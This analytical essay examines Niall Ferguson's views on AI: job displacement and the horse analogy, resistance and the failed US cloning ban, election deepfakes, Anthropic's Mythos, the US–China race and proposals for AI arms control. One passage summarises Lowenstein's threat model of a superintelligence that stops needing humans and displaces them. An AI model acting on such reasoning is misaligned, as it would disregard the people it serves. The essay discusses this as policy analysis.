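Ferguson wrote that over three centuries new machines had eliminated the jobs of handloom weavers, stenographers, telephone operators and elevator operators without causing protracted mass unemployment, and that employment, productivity and wages had all risen in the long run. He was gloomier about the future. He thought white-collar employment would probably shrink "right across the board", from law to entertainment, and that AGI might make it senseless to employ humans in most roles, including running companies.

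As evidence, Ferguson cited McKinsey's estimate that automation could take over tasks filling 29.5% of US working hours by 2030, compared with 21.5% without generative AI. This is not an estimate of lost jobs, because workers may spend the time saved on their remaining tasks. Ferguson also had a personal reason to distrust such forecasts. In his 2023 column, he recalled that about seven years earlier he had heard Altman assure an audience that self-driving vehicles would make every American truck driver redundant within five years.

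In that column he joked that everyone who wrote for a living, except him, would have to retrain as a truck driver. By June 2026 he found it "quite plausible" that he was "essentially a mid-twentieth-century horse". He said Google's Gemini could write well-researched historical articles very quickly, with only occasional fabrications, and that AI forecasting systems seemed as good as the best humans. The makers of one such system, AIA Forecaster, also said it matched the best humans, but the median forecast on Metaculus was that LLMs would not overtake human forecasters until June 2027.

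Britain had about 1.3 million horses in 1811 and 3.3 million in 1911, but only 1.9 million by 1924. The number of horses on US farms peaked at roughly 20 million between 1910 and 1920 and fell to 1.6 million by 1974. Ferguson blamed both the steam engine and the internal combustion engine, but in his British figures the horse population more than doubled during the century of steam and fell only after motor vehicles arrived. This suggests that one technology can increase demand for a worker for generations before a later one removes it. If so, healthy employment figures today are weak evidence of what AGI would do to jobs.

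Ferguson took the comparison from a 2023 paper by the historian Matthew Lowenstein, which dealt with more than jobs. Lowenstein argued that a more intelligent species can greatly benefit a less intelligent one while it has a use for it, but that the less intelligent species is ruined soon after the other stops depending on it. The surviving horses live on human goodwill. Humans would depend in the same way on a superintelligence, but nobody knows how to program one that reliably values them. It could also find more valuable uses for the resources that keep humans alive, so it would give up more by keeping people than people give up by keeping horses. Lowenstein expected the replacement of humans to take less than a decade.

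Economists usually answer that technology creates jobs as well as destroying them. Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal, whom Ferguson quotes, says it does so by making some workers more productive, giving rise to new businesses, and making goods cheaper, which leaves consumers with money to spend on other things. Seb Krier goes further, arguing that people will keep a comparative advantage even alongside AGI, as long as a human and an AGI together do at least slightly better than the AGI alone.

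Comparative advantage means being the producer who gives up least by doing a task. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 20 sales calls in an hour, while a person can do only one of either. The AI gives up five reports for each call it makes, and the person gives up one. If there is too little AI to do everything, more gets done when people make the calls. But a person's hour of calls saves only three minutes of the AI's time, and no employer will pay more for that hour than those three minutes cost. The theory therefore implies that people will have something useful to do, but not that they will earn a living wage. Horses could still pull ploughs in 1950, but farmers got rid of them because tractors were cheaper than the horses' keep. Ferguson's own objection, that Krier doesn't say how long the human contribution will last, is also fair.

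Unlike horses, people can own shares in the companies that replace their labour, vote for pensions and learn other trades. Horse numbers fell because owners bred fewer of them once they were obsolete. Ferguson suggests that falling human fertility may be a similar response, with people sensing their own redundancy, but birth rates were falling decades before chatbots existed. People also spend wages, which horses did not, so replacing them could set off an economic spiral that replacing horses did not. Ferguson cites a scenario by Citrini Research in which laid-off office workers spend less, squeezed companies buy more AI, and US unemployment reaches 10.2% by June 2028.

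Property and votes protect people only while human institutions enforce them. They are a good answer to Ferguson's fear of becoming unemployable, but not to Lowenstein's fear of a superintelligence that no longer needs human consent.

So far the evidence shows job losses only in particular occupations. Ferguson cites research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment fell 6% in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, or 16% after controlling for other variables, while employment of older workers rose. Critics attribute the fall to interest rates, among other things. Ferguson thought it might be only the beginning.

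Ferguson also cites the economist Steven Davis, who argues that an AI shock would be less painful than the shock of Chinese competition after 2001 because it would be spread more widely across the country. In June, Ferguson conceded that Americans were turning against AI before they had really felt its effects, and said this might be paranoia or prescience.

### Resistance and the cloning law

In 2024 Ferguson was certain that people would resist AI, and nearly as certain that their resistance would fail in the workplace. He cited the textile workers who smashed machines in London in 1675 and in Leicester in 1773, and the Luddites, who did the same from 1811 until the authorities crushed them. He added that unions represented only 1.3% of American workers in financial services and 2.3% in professional and business services. His modern examples of resistance included the Hollywood strikes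 of 2023, which support his prediction poorly because both ended in contracts that restricted the studios' use of AI.

He thought political resistance could succeed if both the public and the elites became frightened, and his main example was human cloning. He wrote that the United States passed the Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2003 six years after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep.

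The House of Representatives approved the bill by 241 votes to 155 on 27 February 2003, but the Senate never considered it, according to *Cloning*, a legislative summary from the National Institutes of Health. The last step recorded in the text of the U.S. Congress' *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2003* (2003) is its placement on the Senate calendar on 3 March. Ferguson also described the bill as a ban on cloning with federal funds, but it would have made human cloning a crime for anyone, public or private, with up to ten years in prison.

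Hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning to produce children. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, the bills failed because most Republicans also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, while most Democrats wanted to allow it. As of July 2006, there was still no US law prohibiting all cloning research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006).

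Opponents of human cloning won some restrictions. The US government withheld funding, the Food and Drug Administration said it would refuse permission to clone a human being, and some states passed bans. By 2005, over thirty countries had banned all human cloning. But Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloned embryos, so the difficulty and danger of the procedure may explain much of the restraint. Research also continued, and in 2013 scientists in Oregon, which had no law on cloning, carried out the first successful human cloning experiments.

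This weakens Ferguson's precedent. Public alarm can slow a technology without a national ban, but the methods that worked against cloning are poorly suited to AI. Withholding federal money, for example, does little to slow an industry financed by private investors. The bill's failure also shows that legislators who agree on a danger may still pass nothing if they disagree about what to allow.

The backlash has arrived much as he predicted. In June 2026 he reported that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, and that state legislators had introduced around 370 AI measures in 2026, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers. He had thought AI would soon become a partisan issue and was struck that hostility to it crossed party lines. In a poll he cited, two-thirds of Americans were concerned about AI's rapid development. Among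 Trump voters, 60% were worried about it and almost 80% wanted more regulation.

By then the hostility had led to little federal regulation. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, and said states should not be allowed to regulate its development. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that asks some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release.

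### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Ferguson ended the March column by promising to write about the politics of AI. In 2023, he had predicted that people would use GPT-4 to "flood the zone" with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI).

AI did appear in election campaigns around the world. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* counted 133 deepfakes in 30 countries and found a significant deepfake campaign in 39% of the elections held since autumn 2023. The International Panel on the Information Environment also found wide use of generative AI in campaigning (IPIE, 2025).

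Much of this use was harmless. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of 78 cases from elections worldwide. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. One of these was the best-known American case, a call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. An impersonator could have recorded it. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project in which "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or staging, outnumbered AI fakes about seven to one in misinformation about the US election.

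*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed American collection, with 231 deepfakes published on social media between May and December 2024. Of these, 169 were still images. At least 149 appeared in a single week in mid-August, around the Democratic convention, and on most days the study found none. The activity therefore looks concentrated in a short period rather than sustained, although the study left out items that were no longer online, and no collection includes fakes that nobody detected. The counts could also miss the use of GPT-4 that Ferguson had most reason to expect, because it mainly produces text, which is harder to trace than a fake video.

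Even if AI had flooded the 2024 elections with false stories, it might have changed few votes. In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay concluded that the outsized effects people had predicted for that year did not happen. Voters have limited attention and mostly rely on a few sources they trust, and those who want false stories already have plenty. The paper cites an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. A campaign must first get voters to listen, which helps explain why AI can out-argue professional canvassers in an experiment without visibly moving an election.

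## AI in the US–China rivalry: from Cold War II to a call for arms control

In his Bloomberg years, Ferguson approached AI's part in Cold War II mainly through computer chips. In an early 2023 column, which his speakers' agency, WWSG, reposted as *all is not quiet on the eastern front*, he wrote that militaries could not do without coal, iron and factories for artillery in 1914, or oil, steel and aluminium in 1939. He thought the modern essentials were high-performance chips, satellites and "algorithmic warfare systems", the kind of software that the American company Palantir was supplying to Ukraine.

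The Biden administration had recently cut China off from the most advanced chips, the tools for making them and the help of American experts. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and the United States needed as large a lead as possible. Ferguson thought export controls had helped hold back the Soviet economy, but was less sure they would work on China, which has a much broader industrial base and produces most of the world's rare earths. He also warned that too much economic pressure could lead Beijing to believe, as Japan had in 1941, that its best hope was to attack soon.

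That September he discussed the subject in an interview with the technology writer Azeem Azhar. *Could AI Push Humanity Into a Second Cold War?* (Casasola, 2023) introduced the interview as a comparison of past and present technological revolutions. Two months later Ferguson told his London audience that semiconductors were "the new oil".

### The race between companies

In his Hoover paper of June 2026, Ferguson combined this worry about chips with his fear of the models themselves. He described two barely controlled races, one between about five American companies and the other between the United States and China. He thought the only constraints on them were growing public anger and physical and financial limits, such as the supply of electricity, chip factories, skilled engineers and investors' money.

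He compared the companies with the five Mafia families of *The Godfather*, who fight over the lucrative new drug trade. His main example was Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and gave more than 50 large organisations access to it, with $100 million of credits. Anthropic presented the project as a precaution, but Ferguson called it a threat to the company's rivals and likened it to the moment when the Tattaglia family is about to take over the drug trade. He wondered whether Amodei was Michael Corleone, the clean-cut son who wins the war between the families.

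Ferguson is guessing at Anthropic's motive, and his comparison of AI companies to the Mafia is weakest where it concerns the state. He wrote that a regulator could no more restrain these companies than the FBI could restrain the Mafia in the 1950s and 1960s. But unlike the Mafia, whose business was secret and illegal, AI companies operate in the open and depend on the law. Ten days after the date on his paper, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", treats the result as licensing in practice, although Trump's June order disclaims any licence requirement.

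Ferguson was right that the United States has no proper AI regulator. He put the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body closest to one, at $10 million, less than a top laboratory pays a senior researcher. But his description of the industry as unregulated was out of date within a fortnight. The government can now stop a release, and does so without published rules. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its testing framework.

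### Mythos and the atomic monopoly

Ferguson thought Mythos mattered much more for the race with China. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. It had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into a way to take full control of a machine. Because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find and fix them all, he expected such models to favour attackers at first. He compared the situation to the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, though he admitted the analogy was imperfect.

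The two leads differ greatly in length. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. Later estimates for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put the gap at or below the bottom of that range. The research group Epoch AI measured the gap in cybersecurity in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026). Sebastian Raschka, in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), used general benchmarks and found that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models.

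| Lead | Months | Share of the atomic monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| American monopoly on the atomic bomb | 48 | 100% |
| Lead over China that Anthropic wants the United States to secure | 12–24 | 25–50% |
| Anthropic's estimate for Mythos | 6–18 | 13–38% |
| Epoch AI's estimate, cybersecurity | 6–7 | 13–15% |
| Raschka's estimate, general benchmarks | 3 | 6% |

The two late estimates leave out part of the gap between the countries. They exclude models that American companies have not released, and they do not measure whether a country has enough chips to run many copies of a good model. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the United States could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry if Washington tightened its controls.

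The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 ended the American monopoly for good, but by the time a Chinese model matches Mythos, American companies will probably have something better. China therefore cannot simply wait for its disadvantage to pass. However, its disadvantage at any moment is smaller than Stalin's was before 1949, because China has a slightly older model, while Stalin had no bomb.

### Taiwan's chips and the temptation to strike first

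Ferguson argued that Xi could reasonably fear an American attack before China had finished building up its forces. He pointed to the Pentagon's January 2026 plan for an "AI-first warfighting force", to press reports about AI in the US-Israeli war against Iran, and to Anthropic's public wish for a long American lead. He believed the reports exaggerated AI's role but still frightened America's adversaries. His direct evidence about Beijing is thin, consisting of an article in which Chen Yixin, the head of state security, called for research into the risks of frontier technologies and for special protection of strategic assets. These measures are defensive and do not suggest that China is planning to strike.

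Ferguson thought China's obvious first move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which would give it control of the advanced chips it lacks. Following the analyst Eyck Freymann, he suggested that China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist.

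Ferguson had changed his mind about what China would gain. In the column WWSG reposted, he wrote that a war would almost certainly destroy TSMC's factories, and that even intact ones could not run without the company's staff and without American, Japanese and European equipment. In 2026 he dismissed the old threats to destroy the factories or stop servicing their machines, arguing that the United States itself depends on the chips and that ASML, the Dutch company that services the machines, might not enforce American sanctions. That answers the threat of deliberate sabotage, but the engineers could still flee, and the factories would still need American and Japanese suppliers.

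A short American lead makes a seizure less attractive. Restaffing and resupplying the factories could easily take longer than the few months a Chinese company needs to match Mythos. China would also be provoking the United States just when, on Ferguson's account, China was most exposed to an American cyberattack.

But a short lead also puts pressure on Washington, by tempting it to use its advantage before it expires. Xi could fear such a move even if no American intended one. Ferguson credited Truman's government with restraint during the atomic monopoly and saw far less of it in Trump's. Nor can either side be sure how large the lead is. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* raises the question of how much superiority would assure victory, and how anyone could measure it without knowing what the rival has built. A lead of a few months therefore gives China little reason to seize Taiwan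 for its chips, but it increases the danger that one side will misread the other.

Ferguson also has a reason to expect a crisis that does not depend on the AI lead. The war with Iran used up American missiles, and Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones. This gives Beijing an opportunity. Ferguson mostly advises Washington to reassure Beijing, which may calm its fears about Mythos but also encourage it to take that opportunity.

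### Keeping advanced models from the public

Ferguson proposed that AI companies make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He thought criminals, lunatics and adversaries were certain to use them, and that nobody should ever have sold such a technology as a cheap chatbot. American industries have policed themselves before, with the government in the background. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every nuclear utility in the country joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

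Competitors who agree to withhold products may violate antitrust law. Ferguson reported in September that the venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had accused Amodei and Altman of wanting to suspend that law and form a cartel. Chinese open-weight models are a harder problem. If they are only months behind, an agreement between American companies would delay criminals by only those months, unless China joined in.

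Ferguson illustrated how people handle dangerous technology by asking whether they had built more nuclear warheads or more nuclear power stations. The world has about 12,300 warheads and 436 working reactors, or 28 warheads for every reactor. The ratio means little, because a reactor is so much larger than a warhead. Reactors supplied 8.6% of the world's electricity in 2022, while nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. His figures also count only current stocks rather than everything people have built. The number of warheads has fallen from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, partly due to the kind of arms control he recommends.

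The nuclear example also counts against his advice to the companies. Ferguson himself blamed the decline of nuclear power partly on political overreaction to a few accidents. Fear limited civilian use while thousands of weapons remained. Withholding advanced models from the public while armed forces keep them could have the same result.

### Negotiating from weakness

Ferguson wanted the United States and China to pursue détente based on arms control. They would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to prevent the spread of Mythos-level models, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. He thought the United States should want this because it is too indebted to afford an arms race.

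Ferguson also explained why Beijing might settle sooner than Moscow did, which his earlier case for détente had not done. The Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up in strategic forces. China, he argued, needs to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to American attack.

A country that is behind may just as easily refuse limits, since accepting them could make its inferiority permanent. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan during the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, and in 2023 Ferguson used that refusal to argue that a freeze on AI would fail. If 2026 resembles the late 1940s, as his analogy holds, the same precedent suggests that China would refuse.

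Ferguson can reply that a non-proliferation regime is less restrictive than a freeze, because both powers could continue their research and the limits would apply mainly to everyone else. His positions of 2023 and 2026 are therefore consistent. But China would be unlikely to sign unless the agreement recognised its right to Mythos-level models, which Ferguson said it did not yet have. China would also have to stop its companies from giving away their best models. Ferguson did not say what Washington should offer in return. The obvious concession is access to advanced chips, but Anthropic wants Washington to restrict that access further.

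The first Cold War supports Ferguson's call for arms control more than he acknowledged. He dated its arms agreements to the 1970s, but Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground in 1963, when the Soviet Union was still well behind in long-range missiles. A weaker power will therefore sometimes sign an arms agreement, although these were narrow and the Cuban crisis had just frightened both governments.

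### Verification and smaller agreements

Kissinger's own proposal was more modest. In "The Path to AI Arms Control" (October 2023), he and Graham Allison urged Biden and Xi to discuss the risks of AI in person and to create an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists. They left the creation of an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear plants, for later. They argued that the methods of nuclear arms control would be hard to apply to AI because private companies lead its development, outsiders can barely observe it, and it moves too fast for long negotiations.

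Huxiu reports that in October 2026 Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt proposed restricting models that cross set thresholds in cyberattack or biological design, and conceded that monitoring would be difficult. Models are harder to track than missile silos, which satellites can count, because a model is a file that a spy can copy. Inspectors could monitor the hardware instead, because advanced chip factories and large data centres are few and hard to hide. Counting chips would show how much a country could train, but not what it was training. It would also miss much of what a company gains by distillation, which is training one model on another's answers.

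How much verification an agreement needs depends on the danger it addresses. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. If AGI threatens the nuclear balance, each superpower must know what the other is building. If the main danger is a terrorist with a biological weapon, both governments already want to prevent it, and each can tighten safeguards at home without inspecting the other.

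This is the strongest argument for smaller agreements. The 1963 treaty covered the tests that each side could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. For AI, governments could begin with a hotline for incidents involving autonomous agents, or with shared methods of testing for biological risks. Biden and Xi made one small agreement in November 2024, affirming that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

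A larger agreement still looks distant. Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but in June Ferguson doubted that the summit had reassured Xi and saw little sign of an AI agreement. In early November Trump told reporters he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His position may allow a hotline but is unlikely to allow the regime Ferguson wants.

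### AI empires and who can pay for them

In their October 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argued that China and the United States were becoming "AI empires". They define an empire as a state whose authority extends over large territories and populations without their clear consent. They think AI suits such a state because it makes scarcity important again. Companies could copy ordinary software at almost no cost, but better AI models require more chips, energy, minerals and capital. The few companies that control the best models are in two countries, and everyone else depends on them. A government may run public services on a model it cannot inspect, and a business may build on one whose owner can raise the price or cut off access overnight.

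According to Huxiu's translation of the essay, nineteenth-century Britain drew its power less from its vast territory than from coaling stations, the Suez Canal, telegraph cables and the sterling system. Chips and models now give the United States and China similar points of control. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June shows that Washington can cut off access to a model. But nobody can cut off a model that a country has already downloaded, and the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones. Dependence on chips is therefore much stronger than dependence on models.

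Ferguson saw a different danger in these free models. He told the Brazilian business publication NeoFeed in 2026 that Chinese models were loyal to Xi and the Communist Party, and that a country adopting them would join "China's artificial intelligence empire". He advised Brazil to align itself with American AI and to use its own cheap electricity and rare minerals to gain influence in Washington. A model's training can spread a government's views abroad, but this gives the government less control than the power to cut off a country's supply.

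According to Infobae, the three authors believe that empires seldom fall to outside enemies and more often exhaust themselves. They describe a trade-off in which a great power can combine any two of technological leadership, global commitments and generous welfare, but hardly all three. Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Гегемония в кредит*, a Russian translation of the essay, that the decisive question may be who can finance the race rather than who reaches AGI first.

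One of their examples is HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906 that made the rest of Britain's fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, while also taking on old-age pensions. The example shows that a technological lead can be expensive to keep. It is weaker evidence that the expense is ruinous, because Britain paid for both the navy and the pensions and still had more of the new battleships than Germany in 1914.

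The economist Andrew Watt objected that the essay confuses real resources with financial claims. Nobody can use the same steel or electricity twice, so the choice between guns and butter is genuine. Debt is different when a government issues the currency it owes. Watt considered American debt a real concern that calls for prudent policy, but not a crushing burden.

Watt's distinction weakens the comparison with Britain after 1945, which needed dollars it could not print. It also weakens Ferguson's Law, which measures decline by interest payments. A government that borrows too much in its own currency can still cause inflation, but it will not run out of money to pay the debt. The three-way trade-off still holds if it is measured in power stations, missiles and skilled workers. By that measure China may be better placed, since Watt thought its electricity-based economy had a fundamental advantage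 over America's reliance on oil.

### Objections to the race

Some scholars reject the idea of a two-sided AI cold war. In "Is There an AI Cold War?" (2021), Joanna Bryson and Helena Malikova checked it against data on AI patents and the market value of the companies holding them. They found little evidence for such a sharp division, and feared that people would use the story to block regulation. Their data are now old, and Ferguson's case is stronger for frontier language models. He noted that the most advanced model from Mistral, the only European AI company he thought worth counting, ranked 114th.

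The fear about regulation has held up well. When Trump postponed an order on voluntary oversight in May 2026, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to interfere with that lead. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a commentary for the London institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) took Anthropic's warnings seriously but did not want them to become a cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

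Ferguson uses the language of races and weapons to argue for restraint, but the same language can easily lead to the opposite policy. A reader who accepts that AI is like the bomb, and that the United States has a brief monopoly, may well conclude that Washington should prolong that monopoly. Anthropic drew much the same conclusion in May, when it urged the United States to lock in a lead of one to two years.
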